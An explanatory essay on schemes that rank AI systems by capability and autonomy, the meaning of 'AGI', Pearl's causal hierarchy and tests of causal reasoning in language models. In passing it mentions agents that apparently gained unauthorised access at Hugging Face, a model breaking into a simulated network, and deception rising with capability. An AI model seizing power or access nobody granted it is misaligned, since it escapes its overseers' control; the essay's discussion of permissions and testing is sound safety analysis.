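Morris and colleagues pair their grid of performance and generality with a separate scale for autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the levels above, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent that acts on its own. Better models make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one, for example by using a very capable model just to correct spelling.

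In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as the developer's decision and define each of five levels by what is left for the user to do. They illustrate all five with one agent, which keeps the same model and tools throughout and has the same task, researching the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| User's role | How the work gets done |
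|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the two share the work, and the user can take over any part. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice. The user can pause it but can't take over. |
| Approver | The agent involves the user only in high-stakes decisions. |
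| Observer | The user watches and can stop the agent in an emergency. |

The two schemes use the word "consultant" differently. In Morris and colleagues' scheme it refers to an AI with little autonomy, but in this one it refers to the user of an agent that does most of the work.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating an agent's level of autonomy. Buyers couldn't get this information from a benchmark score, because an agent that can do little except use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a much more capable one may ask for approval before every step.

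Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the idea into a procedure for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. They give each system two grades from 1 to 5, one for what it can do (C) and one for what the company allows it to do (A). The C grade sets the highest possible A grade. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that A grade is acceptable, and consider a lower one if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

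They describe two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has grade C4, so it could in principle pursue a goal without supervision, but the company runs it at A3, with a person watching, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers make sense of about 20,000 field reports a year. It has grade C3, but the company restricts it to giving advice, which is A2, because a wrong decision about equipment deep in a well is hard to undo and there is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against.

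This procedure avoids the inference that a more capable system should have more freedom. The two cases show that a company can apply it, but they don't yet show that it reduces accidents. A permission also works only if something enforces it. The data-repair system, for example, has a cap on how many times it can repeat a step and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

### Dropping general tiers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a top tier in particular. They argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025) that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undoubtedly worked and changed the world at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have effects.

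They sort definitions of AGI by what each one refers to, and find a fault in every kind.

- Some definitions refer to effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients, which no test of the AI can settle.
- Some refer to a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. These are hard to observe.
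- Most refer to behaviour on tests, and developers can raise test scores without making a system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to arrive over decades, as they did with electricity and computers, because companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve a given task correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They reject the idea that control becomes impossible at some level of capability, because people decide how much power to give an AI.

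The distinction is useful and close to the one between ability and permission, but it holds less well as AI gets better at hacking. A system that can break into other computers can gain power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about AI improving itself, which might bring sudden change, and they want early warning of it. They add that AGI could arrive long before such self-improvement, or after it. Their argument is therefore stronger against "AGI" as a threshold than against a more specific one, such as the AI Futures Project's milestones in AI research.

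In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field. One of their reasons is that researchers who aim for a "general" system can put off deciding what it is for. They call this "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including doing many tasks, handling many types of data, and coping with tasks absent from the training data. A system can be general in one sense but not another, so someone still has to decide which kind of generality is worth having.

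Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and people affected by AI. They consider whether a better definition would solve the problem, and credit Morris and colleagues with separating some of the disagreements. They still prefer to drop general intelligence as a goal, because "intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial for almost any purpose and so encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. This is a strong reason not to organise a field around one term, but a weaker reason to stop measuring breadth, which people may want to know about even if nobody is aiming for it.

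In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna advises against using the word "intelligence" when discussing catastrophic risk. She argues that people associate it with consciousness, or dismiss an impressive result as not "real understanding", when the danger depends on what a system can do. The word also makes people think of mathematics more than politics, although skill at manipulating people may be the greater danger. Krakovna still keeps the idea of general capability and expects planning, scientific research and deception to improve together as models grow, so her advice leaves room for a ranking.

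According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio thinks AI may already have dangerous capabilities and, because its abilities are uneven, wants careful scientific evaluation to find out. However, he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gives AI systems a single score.

### Making a decision with many scales

A manager deciding whether to release a system must eventually say yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales allow 6⁴, or 1,296, different profiles, and the OECD's nine allow almost two million. No regulator could write a rule for each. The ExxonMobil scheme allows only 15 combinations, because a system's permission can't exceed its ability. Zheng and colleagues kept it small because they think people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it.

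One solution is to set a threshold on each scale. A city could require a special review for any system that reaches 4 for autonomy or efficacy, which would apply only to the Waymo car in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table. This brings back a ranking with two tiers, but one made for a particular decision. The car's owner can also see which scores triggered the review and dispute them.

Judging each use separately avoids the weighting problem more completely, because the use determines how much each ability matters. A school choosing a mathematics tutor, for example, has little reason to care about long-term planning. This approach works less well for a model that millions of people will use in ways the developer can't list in advance. The developer may then need some measure of general ability and tests of the most dangerous uses.

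### Risks from abilities in combination

Testing one ability at a time can miss dangers that need several abilities. Suppose a cyberattack requires finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and planning the rest of the operation, and that success at each step is independent of the others. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at the first two steps but only 10% of the time at planning completes about 8% of attacks. If a new version raises planning to 90%, it completes about 73%. A safety team that tracked only the first two skills would miss this ninefold increase.

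Combining systems can have a similar effect. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each part has grade C3, but a supervising agent coordinates them well enough that the whole system has grade C4. Zheng and colleagues therefore insist on grading the complete system.

The way people talk about abilities can also hide these connections. In the comments on Krakovna's post, one reader worries that a list of capabilities prompts people to ask why anyone would build the dangerous ones. Someone concedes in reply that people may assume the abilities are separate and that developers can leave some out. Developers may not be able to do that if skill at deception comes from the same training that makes a model useful and good at understanding the world.

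Testers can catch some combinations of abilities by giving a model a whole task, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it asked models to break into a simulated company network. Such tests cover only the combinations someone thought to try, and they can be slow and expensive. A general score is quicker and cheaper to produce because developers already run the standard benchmarks. Since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, a large jump in the general score is a good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities, including tests the previous model failed.

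## Is causal reasoning a separate step above statistics?

The third tier of the four-tier list depends on the claim that a system which reasons about causes can do things that no product of statistical learning can do. People who make this claim usually rely on Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of causation. But Pearl ranked questions, and applying his ranking to machines requires a further argument.

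### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's "ladder of causation" has three rungs.

- Association: what does seeing one thing tell us about another? Pearl's example, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A shop can work this out from its receipts.
- Intervention: what would happen if someone changed something? The shop might want to know what doubling the price of toothpaste would do to its sales of floss.
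- Counterfactual: what would have happened if things had gone differently? Someone took an aspirin and the headache went away. Would it have gone away anyway?

Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top of his causal hierarchy because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about association and intervention.

The notation separates the first two rungs. P(Y|X) is the probability of Y in the cases where X is true, while P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X true. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with an observer who rolls two dice and reports only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0 and P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) is 1. But if the observer reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the dice are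 unaffected, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) is still 1/6.

### When the records point the wrong way

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 mildly ill and 500 severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 100 of the mild patients and 400 of the severe ones.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
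| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The drug looks harmful in the bottom row, although it raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. The treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

The 58% is P(recovery | drug). To find P(recovery | do(drug)), imagine that the hospital treats everyone. Then 90% of the 500 mild patients and 50% of the 500 severe ones recover, which makes 700 people, or 70%. If it treats no one, 80% and 40% recover, which makes 600 people, or 60%. The general formula is

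P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, *z*) P(*z*),

where the sum runs over the levels of severity *z*. The formula weights mild and severe patients by their shares of all patients, 50% each. The raw figure weights them by their shares of the treated group, 20% and 80%.

This calculation assumes that each case was already mild or severe when the doctors chose the treatment, and that nothing else, such as age, affected both the choice and the recovery. Suppose instead that the hospital gave out the drug at random and recorded severity a week later, and that the drug had made many mild cases severe. The table could contain the same numbers, but the right comparison would be 58% against 72%, and the hospital should stop using the drug. To tell which story is true, someone has to know how the doctors chose and when the staff recorded severity, and the table doesn't show either.

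Observational data can also make a harmful drug look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a symptom found only in people who are naturally resistant to the disease. About 74% of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of the others. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did.

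### What a perfect trial leaves open

A randomised trial avoids the hospital's problem because a coin toss determines who gets the drug, so severity can't affect who receives it. Researchers can use such a trial to answer questions on the second rung, but not always those on the third. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a case that amounts to comparing two drugs.

| | Half of the patients | The other half | Survive if all take it | Survive if none do |
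|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Survive either way | Die either way | 50% | 50% |
| Drug B | Survive only with the drug | Survive only without it | 50% | 50% |

Drug A affects no one, while drug B saves half of the patients and kills the other half. In a trial of either drug, about 50% of both the treated and untreated patients would survive, however large the trial.

Suppose a patient took the drug and died, and the family asks whether the drug was to blame. If it was drug A, the patient would have died anyway, but if it was drug B, the patient would certainly have lived without it. The trial results are the same for both drugs, so they can't answer the family's question. Knowing how the drug works might answer it. A blood test that identified the people drug B harms might also help, because researchers could then run the trial on each half separately.

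### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung almost always leave some questions on the higher rungs open, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost always" means that if one picked the mechanisms behind the data at random, from any smooth distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. Exceptions do exist. For example, if an outcome always copies its cause, a trial reveals everything, including the counterfactuals. But in general, more data of the same kind don't answer the open questions, and a billion hospital records would only give the 58% and the 72% more precisely.

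The theorem concerns what data can determine without added assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make causal conclusions impossible, and much of their field is finding assumptions that allow them. In the hospital example, the assumption about severity was enough to calculate the 70% and the 60% from the records.

The theorem applies to anyone who has only the data, so it does not rank machines either. A professor of medicine who knew only the hospital's table would face the same limit as a neural network. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) likewise describes the ladder as separating "classes of causal queries".

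Pearl himself used the ladder to rank machines, arguing that deep learning stays on the bottom rung as long as it only optimises some property of the data it observes. This is a good objection to a system trained on records like the hospital's, but it fits today's language models less well. Developers also train these models by trial and reward. Bareinboim and colleagues put this method, reinforcement learning, beside the second rung in their table because it involves acting and seeing what happens. When a coding agent changes one line and runs the program again, it is doing a small experiment. The text that models learn from also includes many reports of other people's experiments.

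### What success requires

Researchers at Google DeepMind asked what a system must have learned if it does its job well, rather than what it can learn from given data.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have all received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that did the job equally well would need the same knowledge.

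The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's decisions. In a simplified version, suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover, and the true recovery rate with a drug is 70%. An observer who doesn't know this rate tells the agent that the patient will get the drug with probability *p*, and will otherwise get something that always prevents recovery. The chance of recovery is then 0.7*p*, so the best policy is to predict recovery when *p* is above about 0.714, where that chance exceeds one half. The observer tries different values of *p*, finds that the agent switches its prediction at about 0.714, and divides 0.5 by that number to get 70%. Other mixtures of changes reveal other parts of the model, including which variables affect which.

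The result has demanding assumptions.

- The agent must do nearly as well as possible under a very large set of changes, covering all the relevant variables and random mixtures of changes to them.
- Its decision must not affect the environment. Predicting whether a patient will recover qualifies, but treating the patient doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that a longer proof could drop this condition.
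- The best decision must depend on what the environment is like, since otherwise the agent has no need to adapt.
- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the theorem excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable never affects the best decision.

If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers a slightly inaccurate model and may miss some weak causal links.

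A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result about planning. In this case the agent's actions do affect its surroundings. A world model here is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then work out each *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

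√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Agents that can pursue longer plans must have learned more accurate models. For example, suppose an action works half the time, and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, the error in its model's estimate of how often the action works is at most 0.11. If it can handle goals with 501 steps, the error is at most 0.03.

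Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and rules that don't change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. However, an agent that optimizes only for the immediate outcome of its next action needs no world model, and nobody can extract one from its choices. The result seems to hold even when the agent sometimes fails. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still had a low average error.

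Planning also takes less causal knowledge than adapting. Suppose a warning light and an alarm in a warehouse always come on together. A robot can plan its route without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone removes the light, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the alarm will still sound. The 2025 theorem guarantees only the knowledge needed for planning.

Neither theorem shows that a particular language model understands causes, because nobody has shown that any language model performs nearly as well as possible under such a wide range of changes or goals. The 2025 result shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. But both results hold however developers build and train the agent, so an agent that adapts or plans this well has learned a model of its world, even if statistical learning produced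 it.

### Reciting causes or learning to find them

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known argument that language models don't really reason about causes. For example, a scientist could use measurements from many mountains to infer that air gets colder with altitude, while a language model can read this on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text states the causal knowledge that the data are supposed to lack. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because it has seen the relevant fact and learned to associate it with the question. If so, the model would repeat causal claims like a parrot, including any false ones it had read.

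Their early tests gave this some support. One set had 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right and Meta's OPT got 20%. GPT-4 later got them all right, but an earlier version of the paper was public by then, so the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. Zečević and colleagues admit that proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in a model's training data, which is extremely difficult.

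Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that text contains conclusions but also descriptions of what people changed, what happened next and why, as in scientific papers and accounts of fixing software. Data from an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads about them later. A system might therefore learn how to find causes from text, much as a student could learn to do science from a textbook full of past experiments.

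They tested this with a small neural network that learned only by imitating an expert's records. Each record involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. D never affected E in the training records, but in the test the network had to raise E, and D was the main influence on it. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and got close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of the simpler rules the researchers tried, including rules based on correlation.

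The network couldn't have recited the link between D and E from its training records, because they didn't contain it. This counts strongly against the claim that passive training can teach only causal facts. But a world of five variables is very simple, and the network always had enough turns to test each one. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could also apply the approach to a new case in a game about objects' colours, shapes and textures, but only when the examples in its instructions included explanations. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems will do better if they also learn from the results of their own actions.

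The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zečević and colleagues themselves count a system as "causal" with respect to a question if it gives the right causal answer, wherever it got the fact. Similarly, a doctor who learned from a book that smoking causes cancer knows a causal fact without having done the experiment. A reasoner differs from a parrot in how it handles new cases, so telling them apart requires questions whose answers nobody has written down.

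### Tests with unfamiliar questions

CLadder, released in 2023, was an early attempt to supply such questions. The program generates questions on all three of Pearl's rungs from a causal diagram and a set of probabilities, and computes the correct answers. The best language models now score more than 90%, and many researchers have taken such results as evidence of causal reasoning.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores don't support this conclusion. The researchers generated 9,866 new questions and looked for shortcuts to the answers. For many of the questions about an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gave the right answer. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only superficial features of the text. When the researchers deleted the background conditions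 and the causal diagram, which are needed to work out the answer properly, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

This last result shows that we can't use CLadder to distinguish reasoning from guessing. It doesn't prove that the models can't reason, since a clever student who lost half of the question might also guess from the two probabilities. Guessing this way is much like the hospital's mistake of comparing 58% with 72%, so a better test would include many cases in which it fails. The study's other result is stronger evidence against the models. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with very similar questions.

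*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) is a very different test, in which language models do the experiments themselves. Each model had to find which variables in a simulated population directly caused an outcome and estimate the size of their effects. The variables had random strings for names, so remembered facts were no help. Each model had a fixed budget, and running an experiment used more of it than observing cases. The study covered 13 models and 6,727 attempts.

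The hard part is telling direct causes from indirect ones. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A will change the outcome even if A has no direct effect on it. To find out whether A has a direct effect, the model has to hold B fixed while it changes A. In the simpler version of the task, where every effect was linear, the models ran such controlled experiments only at the largest budget, and then in only 15% of attempts. Of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace to a cause, 94% came from how the models designed their experiments, and few came from misreading the results.

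When the researchers supplied data from well-controlled experiments, one mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 simulated worlds. With the same amount of data from badly controlled experiments, it found them in only nine. These are small numbers from a single model, but the first result is hard to explain as recitation because the variables had random strings for names.

The models' success also depended heavily on their budget, tools and instructions. With 125 times the budget, the share of attempts that found the right causes rose from 17% to 78%, mostly because the models could test more variables. Basic statistical tools helped several models. Three models ran controlled experiments only when given a written five-step procedure, and they still did worse than stronger models. A fixed "causal" or "statistical" label for these models would not have shown these effects.

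Models designed experiments poorly in the same year that models broke into a well-defended simulated network. One likely reason for the difference is that a computer system usually responds quickly and clearly to each attempt, so a model can find what works by trying many things. In Liu and colleagues' test, each trial cost money and gave noisy results. Medicine and economics are more like that test, but they often also have hidden causes, which the test left out.

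There is less evidence about the top rung. The 2026 survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* reports that research has mostly tested whether models understand causal statements in text, and calls for more work on interventions and counterfactuals.

### Causal answers from statistical systems

The evidence suggests that ordinary statistical learning can produce the abilities that the causal tier is supposed to add. Such systems have found causal links that were absent from their training and have identified causes among variables with meaningless names. They can also fail badly at designing an experiment or answering a reworded question. "Statistical" and "causal" therefore work better as names for kinds of question than for tiers of system. A learned system may answer either kind well or badly, depending on the subject, the evidence it has and whether it can experiment.

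Defenders of the tier can point to an advantage of systems with an explicit causal model, like the one DARPA hoped its third wave would build. A reviewer can see an arrow from severity to treatment in the model and ask the hospital whether it belongs there. A language model may give the right answer without listing its assumptions, and its explanations are unreliable. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models for some medical decisions, but being easier to check doesn't make a system right. If an engineer drew the arrow the wrong way round, the software could calculate flawlessly and still recommend withdrawing a drug that works.

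People sometimes dismiss a risk from AI because the system is "only statistics". In the hospital example, that limitation would cause the harm. Software that followed the raw recovery rates would withhold the drug, and 600 of the 1,000 patients would recover when 700 could have.

The phrase is no more reassuring about very capable systems, because it describes how developers made a system, not what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra is a product of statistical learning, yet it broke into the UK's simulated network. The theorems of Richens and colleagues also make it hard to argue that an agent can reliably carry out long plans in the real world without having learned anything about how the world works. Their assumptions are strict, but anyone who relies on the claim that such an agent has learned nothing about the world should be able to name the assumption that fails.

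Calling a learned system "only statistics" reflects a sensible worry that it may fail when conditions change, which is a reason to test it under changed conditions. For a cyberattack, the useful test is whether the model can work out why its first attempt failed and find another way in.

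## How tiers shape the meaning of intelligence and public debate

People who call a system "only statistics" often mean that it isn't really intelligent. Whether they are right depends on what intelligence is, and schemes that rank AI systems usually rely on some answer to that, even if their designers didn't intend one. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) ranks machines by what they can learn, as the ACM hierarchy does, and presents the ranking as needing no definition of intelligence. Yet it concludes that no machine built so far has any intelligence, and that conclusion requires some idea of what would count as intelligence.

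### Four definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, puzzle or other task in which the agent acts, sees what happens and receives rewards. They turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which may be a program or a person.
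- μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
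- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights strongly affect an agent's score. Suppose a guessing game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 20, though chess would take far more. The guessing game then has a weight of 1/32, and chess about one in a million. An agent that plays perfect chess and does nothing else scores about 0.000001. One that earns half the reward in the guessing game and loses every game of chess scores about 0.016, which is over 16,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore rate Deep Blue very low, below a crude program that mostly repeats whatever has earned it rewards before.

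They base the weights on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this rule too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights are poorly suited to safety work. A company's computer network is a complicated environment, so a model that learned to break into one would barely raise its Υ score.

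Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find *K*, one would have to check whether any shorter program describes the same environment, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. Υ also depends on the programming language, because an environment with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another. Changing the language can therefore change which of two agents ranks higher. Testers could estimate Υ from a random sample of environments, but Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

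François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence shouldn't be measured by skill, because developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by writing knowledge into it or training it on unlimited data. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, taking into account what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. If one player gets good at a new card game after ten rounds and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up playing equally well. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has puzzles that require only knowledge people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects don't suddenly vanish.

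Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree within some range of tasks. This conflicts with the four-tier list, which treats "general" as a level that a system either reaches or doesn't.

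*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Aguilera Briones warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily pass, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it mostly measures aptitude for one type of puzzle. Both skill and learning matter for safety. Hacking ability is still dangerous if it took enormous amounts of training to develop, and a fast learner might pick up a dangerous skill that nobody had tested for.

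Other definitions are less abstract. The ten-area AGI score measures how closely a system matches a well-educated adult. Economic definitions depend on what work a system can do or how much money it makes. Keep the Future Human reports that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue. Under a definition like that, a price war could delay when a system counts as AGI, even if the technology stayed the same.

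The table below applies the four definitions to four examples. Deep Blue's rating in the first column comes from Legg and Hutter, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| | Success over all computable tasks | Efficiency in learning | Likeness to an educated adult | Economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Pocket calculator | Close to zero | None | Very low | Low |
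| Six-year-old child | Unknown | High | Moderate | None |
| Language model | Unknown | Disputed | High, with gaps | High |

Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that people disagree because they are thinking of different time scales. An adult can do more tasks immediately, while a child may need time to learn them. The child therefore ranks above the adult for learning but below for economic output. Legg and Hutter don't know how even an adult would score on their formula for intelligence. Human brains are quite specialised for handling information from human senses, so some learning algorithms might not score far below an adult.

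### Moving goalposts

In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By that standard, a program that plays good chess is a success. But as Chollet recounts, the writer Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever a machine managed such a task, critics would say "that's not thinking", a pattern known as the AI effect.

Chollet thinks these critics have a point. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and can probably learn many other things. The same inference doesn't work for Deep Blue. Engineers did much of the learning and built the results into the machine, so Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its play to them.

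This justifies changing one's mind when a task turns out to have a shortcut, but not refusing to ever specify what result would be convincing. The AI effect can also lead people to underestimate a danger, which is one reason Krakovna avoids the word "intelligence" when discussing risk.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, but that leading AI companies now try to erase it.

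### How "AGI" changed its meaning

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did more than anyone to spread the term AGI. According to his article *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about AI with broad abilities at human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel only later learned of Gubrud's earlier paper.

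Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the existing term "strong AI" partly because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak. The philosopher John Searle had also used it differently, to mean that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the common factor in people's scores on mental tests, but he had doubts about all three words. He questioned "general" because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems than others.

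The community behind the term was small. Musser describes researchers who kept working through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when funding and interest were low. Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase" to others. These researchers expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they didn't make that part of the term's meaning, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

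Many people now use "AGI" to mean AI that is better than people at nearly everything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that others use it to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. This drift in meaning can change what a promise covers. Suppose a company had promised in 2020 to get outside approval before building AGI. The promise might have applied to the chatbots of 2022 if the word meant a system able to do many kinds of mental work, but if it meant a superhuman system, the company could have kept building for years without approval.

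Musser's three experts also disagree about whether AGI exists, after OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model might mark its arrival.

Agüera y Arcas still thinks, as he and Norvig argued in 2023, that AGI arrived with language models. He considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Knowing some physics, for example, helps a system predict the next word of a physics lesson. In people, however, language and reasoning can be separate, since some who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation.

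Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason much better despite having read far less. Today's models need to train on a large part of the internet. This is close to Chollet's objection that developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more data.

Goertzel has used Astra and says it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. His test is about originality, and it is also hard to pass, since most people couldn't do everything an experienced AI researcher can. The three could agree about all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they have different requirements for one.

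### Experiments on labels

Several experiments have tested whether a system's name affects what ordinary people think of it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it brought to mind. They rated "artificial intelligence" as harder to control than a "computer program" and more capable than an "algorithm". This is weak evidence that labels mislead people, because the terms do have somewhat different meanings. When people compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, the term made no significant difference.

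The second experiment changed only the system's name. Its 622 participants read a short story in which a manager or a computer system either assigned an employee maintenance work or rated his phone calls with customers. Overall, people trusted "an algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and considered its decisions fairer. "A sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for judging phone calls and the worst for assigning maintenance.

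Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, compared labels that closely match the lowest two tiers of the four-tier list. In three studies, people who saw a system make a mistake were more forgiving when the researchers had described it as self-learning "AI" than as an "algorithmic" system that follows rules. They expected the rule-based system to repeat its error and the AI to improve. That expectation is often wrong, because many learned systems don't change until their developers update them, and might make the same mistake again before then.

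Companies have a financial reason to use the flattering label "AI". Candrian and Scherer cite a finding that startups in the "AI" business raise 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology startups. They also note that parts of Salesforce's "Einstein AI" run on regression, a simple statistical method.

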